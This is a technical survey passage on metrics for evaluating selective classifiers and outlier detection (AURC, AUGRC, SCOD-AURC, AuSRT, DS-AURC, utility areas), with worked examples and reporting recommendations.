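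The example breaks the requirement of steady improvement only if failure AUROC is the right measure of ranking quality. AURC improves whenever a single error becomes a correct prediction or moves below a correct one in the ranking. Someone who believes that errors among the most confident predictions are worse would say that the third ranking is better in one respect, because it makes no errors up to a coverage of one half, but the first ranking has the lower risk at coverages above 0.55.

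#### The benchmark

Traub and colleagues re-evaluated 13 scores on six image datasets from the FD-Shifts benchmark to see whether this matters in practice. They ranked the scores on each of 500 bootstrap samples per test set, then ordered them by average rank. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Significance tests between pairs of scores indicated that the ranking under each metric was stable, so Traub and colleagues attribute the changes to the metrics rather than chance.

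Another part of the change comes from choosing certain training settings separately for each metric in this comparison. One such setting was whether to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The two rankings could therefore include different versions of the same score.

They also published rankings on the original test sets with identical settings for both metrics. The same three scores lead under AURC and AUGRC on four of the six datasets, the exceptions being CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Some lower-ranked scores still move a long way. On BREEDS, a dataset of broad ImageNet categories, one dropout-based score falls from fifth under AURC to ninth under AUGRC.

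#### Four images in CIFAR-10

A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows that a few images can affect the AURC ranking. DG-Res comes from Deep Gamblers, a training method in which the network learns a separate output for abstaining. MCD-PE is the entropy of a network's softmax output, averaged over many runs with dropout. DG-Res had higher accuracy and failure AUROC than MCD-PE, but MCD-PE had the better AURC.

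DG-Res made 446 errors on the 10,000 test images. The four most confident errors produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, which extend to a coverage of about 0.27. In AURC, an error among the most confident 27% of predictions has a weight between 1.3 and 9.8, so these four added between 0.0005 and 0.0035. They added at most 0.0004 to AUGRC, which averaged 0.0044 for DG-Res over five training runs.

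Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest that AURC may amplify the effect of label noise.

Wrong labels are particularly damaging because they can turn correct predictions into apparent errors, and the more confident the classifier was in such a prediction, the more its AURC rises. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test images have wrong labels, the classifier gets all of them right, and its confidence in them is typical of the rest. These images then fall at random positions in the confidence ranking and add about 0.005 to AURC, nearly as much as MSP's total AURC on CIFAR-10. They add about 0.0025 to AUGRC. On average, then, such label errors raise AURC about twice as much as AUGRC, and the ratio approaches ten only for the few images ranked at the very top.

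Some errors on ambiguous images may be unavoidable with any score. Rabanser and Papernot separate this noise from ranking error, which they define as the accuracy lost by accepting inputs that the classifier is less likely to get right. If every input near the top of the ranking has a 95% chance of being classified correctly, about one in twenty of those predictions will be wrong even with the best possible score. Neither AURC nor AUGRC can distinguish such an error from one that a better score would have ranked lower.

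### Replies in favour of AURC

Confident errors may be the ones a user cares about most. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared sixteen confidence scores for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, over 30 months of new apps. They considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC as their main summary because excess AURC gives more weight to risk at low coverage.

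They point out that the system never refers a confident error to an analyst, even if it refers many other apps. Two scores can also have the same failure AUROC while one has many more confident errors, as in the first two rankings of the toy table.

Generalized risk can also make a poor selector look safe at low coverage. If a system accepts 10% of its inputs and is wrong on 30% of those, its generalized risk is only 3%. For someone who acts on the accepted predictions, 30% is the relevant figure.

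This argument fits the malware study's simulated deployment less well. The system refers 400 apps a month to analysts, on average 11.7% of arrivals, so it runs at about 88% coverage. At that coverage it accepts both an error ranked first by confidence and one ranked halfway down, and both do the same harm. Emphasizing low coverage would suit a system that automatically clears only the apps it is surest about.

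The choice between AUGRC and excess AURC made little difference to the study's ranking of the sixteen scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two orderings. But a correlation of 0.91 still means that scores typically shift by about two places, which is enough to change which one ranks first when the leaders are close.

In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stored collection of captioned images helps to decide which outputs to accept from models that process images and text. The two metrics led to the same conclusions. This is weak evidence about rankings in general, because they compared only two methods, each in a small and a large version. Two metrics are much more likely to agree on whether one addition helps than on the order of 13 similar scores.

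Rabanser and Papernot repeat Cattelan and Silva's objection that a better failure AUROC does not always mean better selective accuracy. In the toy table, the first two rankings have the same failure AUROC, although the first gets its most confident prediction wrong and the second makes no errors up to a coverage of 0.6.

The same objection applies to AUGRC whenever the confidence scores share a classifier, because AUGRC then ranks them exactly as failure AUROC does. Switching from AURC to AUGRC therefore reduces the influence of a few labels, but also makes the metric less sensitive to genuine confident errors.

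### Testing a ranking against its top errors

Whichever metric a developer prefers, it takes little work to find out whether a few images decide a result. The difference in AURC between two methods is a sum over the test inputs:

AURC difference = (1/n) · Σ (weight · loss under the first method − weight · loss under the second)

Each input's term shows how much it contributes to the gap. In the running example, suppose the error that B ranks second is the same one that A ranks fourth. Its weight is 1.283 under B and 0.450 under A, a difference of 0.833. Both scores rank the other error last, so it contributes nothing. The whole AURC gap of 0.833/5 = 0.167 therefore depends on one label.

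The check has five steps:

1. Compute each input's term for the two methods and sort the inputs by the size of the term. If the methods use different classifiers, an input that only one of them gets wrong contributes its full weight.
2. Count how many of the largest terms in the leader's favour must be removed before the gap closes. If the answer is in the hundreds, label errors at the top are an unlikely explanation.
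3. If the answer is small, ask someone to label those images again without seeing either prediction. Mix in some other images that both methods rank highly, including ones they got right, so that the reviewer does not know which images are in dispute.
4. Correct the wrong labels, and drop images that have no clear answer from the test set for both methods. Then recompute both AURCs.
5. Report the result before and after, with the number of images changed.

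Correcting a label keeps the image in the ranking, while dropping the image moves every later input up one place, so the two changes give different AURCs. If the disputed label in the example was wrong, correcting it turns both orders into c c c c w, with an AURC of 0.040. Dropping the image turns both into c c c w, with an AURC of 0.063. The two scores tie in both cases, so A no longer has the lower AURC.

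Each correction or removal of an image must apply to both methods. If a developer removed the five most confident errors of each method separately, the two would be tested on different inputs, and the method with the worse confident errors would gain more. Relabelling only errors also introduces a bias, because it can remove errors caused by wrong labels but can't find wrong predictions that happened to match a wrong label. The other images in step 3 help to catch these.

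This check is still needed after a bootstrap, because resampling does not correct wrong labels. If several mislabelled images all count against the same method, the interval for the AURC difference can be narrow and still lie on the wrong side of zero. The bootstrap is better at exposing a ranking that depends on one image. That image is missing from about 37% of resamples, which usually makes the interval wide.

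The same procedure works for AUGRC with its own weights. Close comparisons are fragile under AUGRC too, but changing one label moves a method's AUGRC by at most 1/n. It moves the gap between two methods by at most 1/n if they share a classifier, and by up to 2/n if their classifiers differ, because the change may add an error to one method and remove one from the other. On 10,000 inputs, a single changed label can close a gap of 0.0005 in AURC. Closing a gap of that size in AUGRC takes at least five changed labels if the methods share a classifier and at least three if they don't.

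Kuboyama measured how many labels it takes to settle comparisons between confidence scores under AUGRC. He compared MSP, softmax entropy and the margin between the two highest class probabilities on ten pretrained image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 CIFAR images. Each classifier's predictions are the same under all three scores, and only the order in which the images are ranked by confidence differs. For example, an image with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 ranks above one with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 by MSP but below it by margin.

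His method reveals the labels one at a time, starting with the inputs whose weights differ most between the scores. It stops only when no possible values of the remaining labels could change the winner, which took between 68% and 91% of the labels. Finding a score guaranteed to be within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC still took 50% to 67%. The method assumes the worst about every unseen label, so these figures overstate how easily a ranking would change in practice. Still, when scores are this similar, the winner under AUGRC can depend on thousands of labels throughout the ranking, so checking the top few errors would not be enough to confirm it.

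## Fitting the metric to how the classifier will be used

The right metric for a system depends on whether the system will receive outliers, what share of its inputs they will be, how much harm accepting one does, and whether the threshold is already fixed. A ranking can therefore be wrong for a particular system even if it holds up when its top errors are checked.

### Whether outliers will occur, and in what share

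If every input will belong to a known class, as when a camera photographs parts from a single production line, the test needs no outliers, and AURC or AUGRC on in-distribution inputs is enough. AUROC alone suits a filter that only has to keep outliers away from the classifier.

Most systems receive both kinds of input. If the outlier share is known, the simplest metric is the pooled AURC. It ranks ID inputs and outliers together and counts every accepted outlier as an error:

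pooled risk at k = (misclassified ID inputs + outliers among the first k inputs) / k

The pooled AURC is the average of this risk over all k, which we calculated earlier as 0.405 for score A and 0.455 for score B. The two risk curves differ only at k = 2, where A has accepted two correct predictions and B has accepted one correct prediction and one error.

AuSRT at α = 0.5 gives the opposite order, because a misclassified ID input counts towards its required TPR. The pooled AURC treats a misclassified input and an outlier as equally bad, so it suits a user who wants only correct answers and hasn't promised that the system will process a certain number of ID inputs.

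The pooled AURC also depends on the share of outliers. Suppose we replace each outlier in the example with several copies that have the same score. With three copies, outliers make up 75% of the inputs and A still has the lower pooled AURC. With four copies, they make up 80% and B has the lower pooled AURC. With ten copies, the pooled AURC is 0.810 for B and 0.824 for A.

The test set should therefore match the share expected in use. Developers don't have to discard images to achieve this, because they can weight the outliers. With n ID inputs, m outliers and an expected outlier share π, each outlier counts as

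π · n / ((1 − π) · m)

inputs, both among the errors and among the accepted inputs. With 1,000 images of each kind and an expected share of 5%, each outlier counts as 0.053 inputs. If nobody knows the share, the developer can compute the pooled AURC at several shares and report where the ranking changes, or use AuSRT, which does not depend on it.

### SCOD-AURC in software

The SCOD-AURC metric in TorchUncertainty, a Python library for uncertainty estimation, differs from the pooled AURC despite the similar name. According to *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.scod_risk_coverage*, it counts only outliers as errors. Its risk at k is the fraction of outliers among the first k inputs, so a misclassified ID input counts as a success. The formula gives 0.177 for score B and 0.306 for score A, which is the opposite of the pooled AURC's order.

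TorchUncertainty's reference page for *SCODAURC* is easy to misread because it repeats the description of ordinary AURC, with predicted classes and true labels. Only the entry for the update method, at the bottom of the page, specifies that the labels are 0 for ID inputs and 1 for outliers.

Users should also check the sign of the score, because the metric requires higher values for outliers. Passing MSP without reversing its sign would reverse the ranking. For score B, that would give 0.823 instead of 0.177.

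The page's example also suggests that the code does not compute the plain average in the formula. Only the least confident of the example's three predictions is wrong, so the average risk is 0.111, but the printed result is 0.0833. That value matches the trapezoidal area divided by the width of the integrated range. With this convention, the running example would give 0.169 for B and 0.313 for A.

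The library can still compute the pooled AURC, because the method stores whatever labels it receives as errors. Passing 1 for both misclassified ID inputs and outliers gives the pooled value, apart from any difference in integration convention.

### A limit on all rejections

AuSRT assumes that the user sets a minimum TPR. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* instead gives the user a budget for rejections of any kind:

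minimise (1 − c) · (accepted errors / all ID inputs) + c · FPR, subject to (rejected inputs / all inputs) ≤ budget

Here c is the relative cost of accepting outliers. It plays the same role as α, but the first term is the generalized risk used in AUGRC, while α weights selective risk.

The paper argues for the budget because users can state it more easily than separate penalties for each kind of wrong decision. The argument against a TPR constraint is that reviewers have limited time and must look at every rejected input, whether or not it turns out to be an outlier.

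Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, 5% of them outliers, and its threshold gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. It then rejects 950 ID inputs and 400 outliers, or 1,350 in total. If the outlier share rises to 30%, the same threshold rejects 700 ID inputs and 2,400 outliers, and the reviewers' queue more than doubles to 3,100. Fixing rejections at 1,350 a day would keep the queue constant, but the system would then accept at least 1,650 of the 3,000 outliers.

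A TPR constraint ensures that a minimum share of ordinary inputs is handled automatically, while a rejection budget limits the reviewers' workload. Franc and colleagues accept that the choice between them depends on the application, but they object to the budget on practical grounds. No simple formula gives the best weight on the likelihood ratio, so finding it requires solving an optimisation problem with a clean sample of outliers.

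#### The corresponding area

*Plugin estimators* evaluates selectors by plotting a cost-weighted risk against the fraction of rejected inputs. Each accepted error counts 1 − c, each accepted outlier counts c, and the risk is their sum divided by the number of accepted inputs. At c = 0.5, the area under this curve is half the pooled AURC, and at c = 1 it is the SCOD-AURC. In the running example, A has the lower area when c is below 0.58, and B does when c is above it.

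The paper's main experiments use c = 0.75 and a test set in which half the inputs are outliers. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with house numbers as outliers, the area was 0.318 for MSP, 0.295 for SIRC and 0.223 for the paper's own combination of MSP and activation size. Li and colleagues later tested the same kind of combination on CIFAR-100 with equal costs and found almost no difference from MSP. The studies also used different networks, outliers and settings, so the difference in costs is only one possible reason their results differ.

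### What an accepted outlier costs

Most published AuSRT values use α = 0.5, but a user can derive a more suitable α from the harm that each mistake does. Let an accepted outlier do harm H_o and an accepted error harm H_e, and let π be the outlier share. The average harm per input is

(1 − π) · TPR · selective risk · H_e + π · FPR · H_o.

At a given TPR, the SCOD risk ranks selectors in the same order as this average harm if

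α = π · H_o / (π · H_o + (1 − π) · TPR · H_e).

If 5% of inputs are outliers, the TPR is 90% and an accepted outlier is three times as harmful as an accepted error, α is 0.15. At the same outlier rate and TPR, an accepted outlier would have to be 17 times as harmful for α to be 0.5.

This can change which method is best. At α = 0.15, MSP is better than ASH on all five ImageNet outlier sets, although ASH had the better published AuSRT on three of them.

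The formula for α contains the TPR, so a fixed α represents different harms at different points on the AuSRT curve. A user with a target TPR should compute α at that TPR. Others can compute α at the lowest and highest TPR they would consider and check whether both values rank the classifiers the same way.

### One threshold for outliers and another for errors

All the metrics so far rank inputs by a single score. Many systems use two, one for detecting outliers and one for detecting errors, and accept an input only if both are high enough. Li and colleagues designed the double-scoring (DS) metrics DS-AURC and DS-F1 for such systems.

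DS-F1 measures performance at the best pair of thresholds. Precision is the fraction of accepted inputs that are correctly classified ID inputs, and recall is the fraction of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2 · (accepted correct predictions) / (accepted inputs + all ID inputs),

and DS-F1 is the highest value that any pair of thresholds reaches.

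In the running example, suppose the system uses B to detect outliers and A to detect errors. The threshold on B accepts the first five inputs in B's ranking, which removes every outlier. The threshold on A accepts the first four in A's ranking, which removes both errors. Only the three correct predictions pass both thresholds, so F1 = 6/(3 + 5) = 0.75. With either score alone, F1 is at most 6/(4 + 5) = 0.67.

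DS-AURC spans the full range of ID coverage and uses the lowest pooled risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level. Averaged over the five levels, the pooled risk is 0.275 for A alone, 0.297 for B alone and 0.130 for A and B together. The values for A and B alone differ from their pooled AURCs of 0.405 and 0.455 because the horizontal axis of DS-AURC counts only ID inputs.

#### What the experiments found

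Li and colleagues combined MSP with various outlier scores. The table shows some of their results, with the pooled risk averaged over ID coverage as above. Gram is a score based on correlations between a network's internal features.

| Scores | CIFAR-100, near outliers | CIFAR-100, far outliers | ImageNet, near outliers | ImageNet, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
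| MSP and ReAct | 0.200 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| MSP and Gram | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.097 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

A second score helped most on far outliers. It helped little on near outliers, except for the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, the best pair on far outliers included Gram, even though Gram alone had an area of 0.549, the worst of all the scores tested. A score that ranks inputs badly overall can still identify some outliers that MSP accepts.

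Li and colleagues also tried error scores other than MSP, but those results are unreliable. With ViM as the error score and MSP as the outlier score, they report a DS-AURC of 0.673 on near outliers. It should be at most 0.203, because a ViM threshold that accepts every input would give the same result as using MSP alone. With ReAct as the error score, the results are almost the same as for the outlier score alone. Both patterns could arise if the code tried only error thresholds between 0 and 1, which is the range of MSP but not of ViM or ReAct. The table above is unaffected because every row uses MSP as the error score.

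#### Why DS-AURC is optimistic

Using one score is a special case of using two, with one of the thresholds set to accept everything. The best pair of thresholds therefore does at least as well as the best single threshold at every coverage, so DS-AURC is never higher than the AURC of either score alone. The paper's appendix proves this, but its introduction states the inequality backwards.

Adding a second score is guaranteed not to raise DS-AURC, so a lower value is not in itself evidence that the score is useful. Even random numbers would probably lower it slightly on a finite test set, because some threshold would happen to exclude a few errors.

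Computing the metric also involves choosing thresholds on the test data, including the test outliers, which a developer does not have in advance. Li and colleagues measured the effect on F1 by choosing thresholds on CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as outliers, then testing them with handwritten digits as outliers. The values are percentages.

| Scores | Thresholds from validation data | Best thresholds on test data |
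|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The DS-F1 is 31.9%, but a system with its thresholds set in advance would reach 26.0%. This 5.9-point gap is much larger than the 1.1 points that the second score still adds under realistic conditions. DS-AURC is useful for estimating what a pair of scores could achieve, but a comparison meant to guide deployment should use thresholds chosen on validation data, preferably with a different kind of outlier.

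The optimal selector puts a single threshold on a weighted sum of conditional risk and likelihood ratio, so using two thresholds is suboptimal even with ideal scores. Two thresholds treat an input that narrowly passes both tests the same as one that passes both easily. But they use only the order of each score, so they avoid the scaling problem that affected GradNorm and ODIN.

### When the threshold is already fixed

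Once a developer knows the required TPR or coverage, the results at that point should decide the comparison instead of an area.

In the running example at α = 0.5, B has the lower AuSRT, but A has the lower SCOD risk when the required TPR is 0.6 or less. At 0.6, the risk is 0.100 for A and 0.125 for B, so A is the better choice for a user who needs to accept only 60% of ID inputs.

A similar reversal appears in the SSB-Hard results of Franc and colleagues, where the likelihood ratio alone has more than twice SIRC's AuSRT but a slightly lower SCOD risk at 90% TPR.

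What the user has fixed determines what to report:

- If the system must process a given fraction of ordinary inputs, report the selective risk and FPR at that TPR.
- If reviewers can handle a given number of rejections, report the pooled risk at the corresponding total coverage.
- If the error rate has a ceiling, report the highest coverage that stays below it.

The highest acceptable coverage under a risk ceiling can be unstable. On ID inputs, score B's risk is 0 at coverage 0.2, then 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40 at coverages 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With a ceiling of 0.25, B's highest acceptable coverage is 0.8, the same as A's. Lowering the ceiling to 0.20 reduces it to 0.2 for B but only to 0.6 for A. Readers should therefore see the risk-coverage curve near the ceiling as well as the highest acceptable coverage.

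TorchUncertainty has functions for risk at a fixed coverage and coverage at a fixed risk. The SCOD versions of these functions, like the library's SCOD-AURC, count only outliers as errors.

Reporting TPR, selective risk and FPR separately lets each reader compute the pooled risk for their own outlier share π:

pooled risk = [(1 − π) · TPR · selective risk + π · FPR] / [(1 − π) · TPR + π · FPR]

When score A accepts its first six inputs, the pooled risk is 0.50 if half of the inputs are outliers and 0.27 if 5% are.

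The threshold should be chosen on validation data, and the results should be measured on separate test data and reported with confidence intervals. If 24 of 800 accepted ID inputs are misclassified, the selective risk is 3.0%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 4.2%. If none of 300 accepted ID inputs are misclassified, the true risk could still be as high as 1%.

### Errors that cost different amounts

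Every calculation so far has weighted all errors on ID inputs equally. Lei and colleagues prove that AURC can reverse the ranking a user would choose when some errors are more serious than others.

Suppose two systems each answer five questions and get one wrong. Both rank a practice algebra problem second by confidence and a drug dose question fourth. An error on the algebra problem does 1 unit of harm, and an error on the drug dose does 10. The first system gets the drug dose wrong and has an AURC of 0.09, while the second gets the algebra problem wrong and has an AURC of 0.257. The first system looks much better because its error comes later in the ranking, even though that error does ten times as much harm.

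Lei and colleagues compare systems by utility. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on the error. A refusal earns 1 if the question has no answer and otherwise loses a fixed amount. They keep the k highest-ranked of n answers, replace the rest with refusals, and compute the area under the curve of average utility against k/n. In the example, this area is 0.38 higher for the second system. This metric and AURC would rank the systems in the same order if the drug-dose error lost less than about 3.7.

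Replacing the 0/1 loss in AURC with the cost of each error still ignores the value of correct answers. Lei and colleagues give an example with two questions. A system has a 10% chance of answering the first correctly, and an error on it costs 0.1. It has a 90% chance on the second, where an error costs 1. The expected cost is 0.09 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so cost-weighted AURC favours answering the first question, which the system will probably get wrong. If a correct answer is worth 1, the second question has the higher expected utility, 0.80 compared with 0.01.

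Unequal costs also affect the selector. If an error on a question costs L and an unnecessary refusal costs R, the system should answer when its probability of being right is at least

(L − R) / (1 + L).

This is Chow's rule with a separate error cost for each input. With R = 2, the system should answer only if its probability of being correct is at least 0.73 when the error cost is 10, and at least 0.97 when it is 100, so a single confidence threshold can't satisfy both.

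The proofs show that reversals can happen but don't establish how often they do. The main experiments, on 20 language models, compared normalized utility area with accuracy instead of AURC. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 answered almost the same fraction of answerable questions correctly (60.6% and 60.5%), but their normalized utility areas were 0.820 and 0.748. Some of this gap is unrelated to unequal costs, because Gemini also refused more of the unanswerable questions (90.4% against 82.1%).

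The costs are language models' estimates, and the models' ranking of 1,500 questions had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking by 25 human annotators. Lei and colleagues set the median cost to 2, and the resulting costs range from 0.07 to 105. A developer with a few clearly distinct kinds of error could avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting the risk separately for each kind.

### What to report

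A paper or internal evaluation that compares selective classifiers should include the following:

- The name and size of each outlier set, with separate results for each before any average.
- The share of outliers in the test set and the share expected in use, for every metric that depends on it.
- The value of α or c, the harms it represents, and the break-even α between the leading methods.
- Which inputs count as errors, which class is positive, and whether coverage includes outliers.
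- The formula for each area, the treatment of ties, and whether AuSRT includes the minimum over higher TPRs.
- The data used to choose thresholds, weights and other settings.
- The classifier's accuracy, plain AURC and AUROC alongside any combined or normalized metric.
- A 95% interval for each difference between methods, from a paired bootstrap, and the variation between training runs if the claim is about a training method.
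- The curves of selective risk and FPR against TPR, with any planned working point marked.
- A file with one row per test input, giving its group, its loss and its scores, so that readers can compute any metric the paper leaves out.
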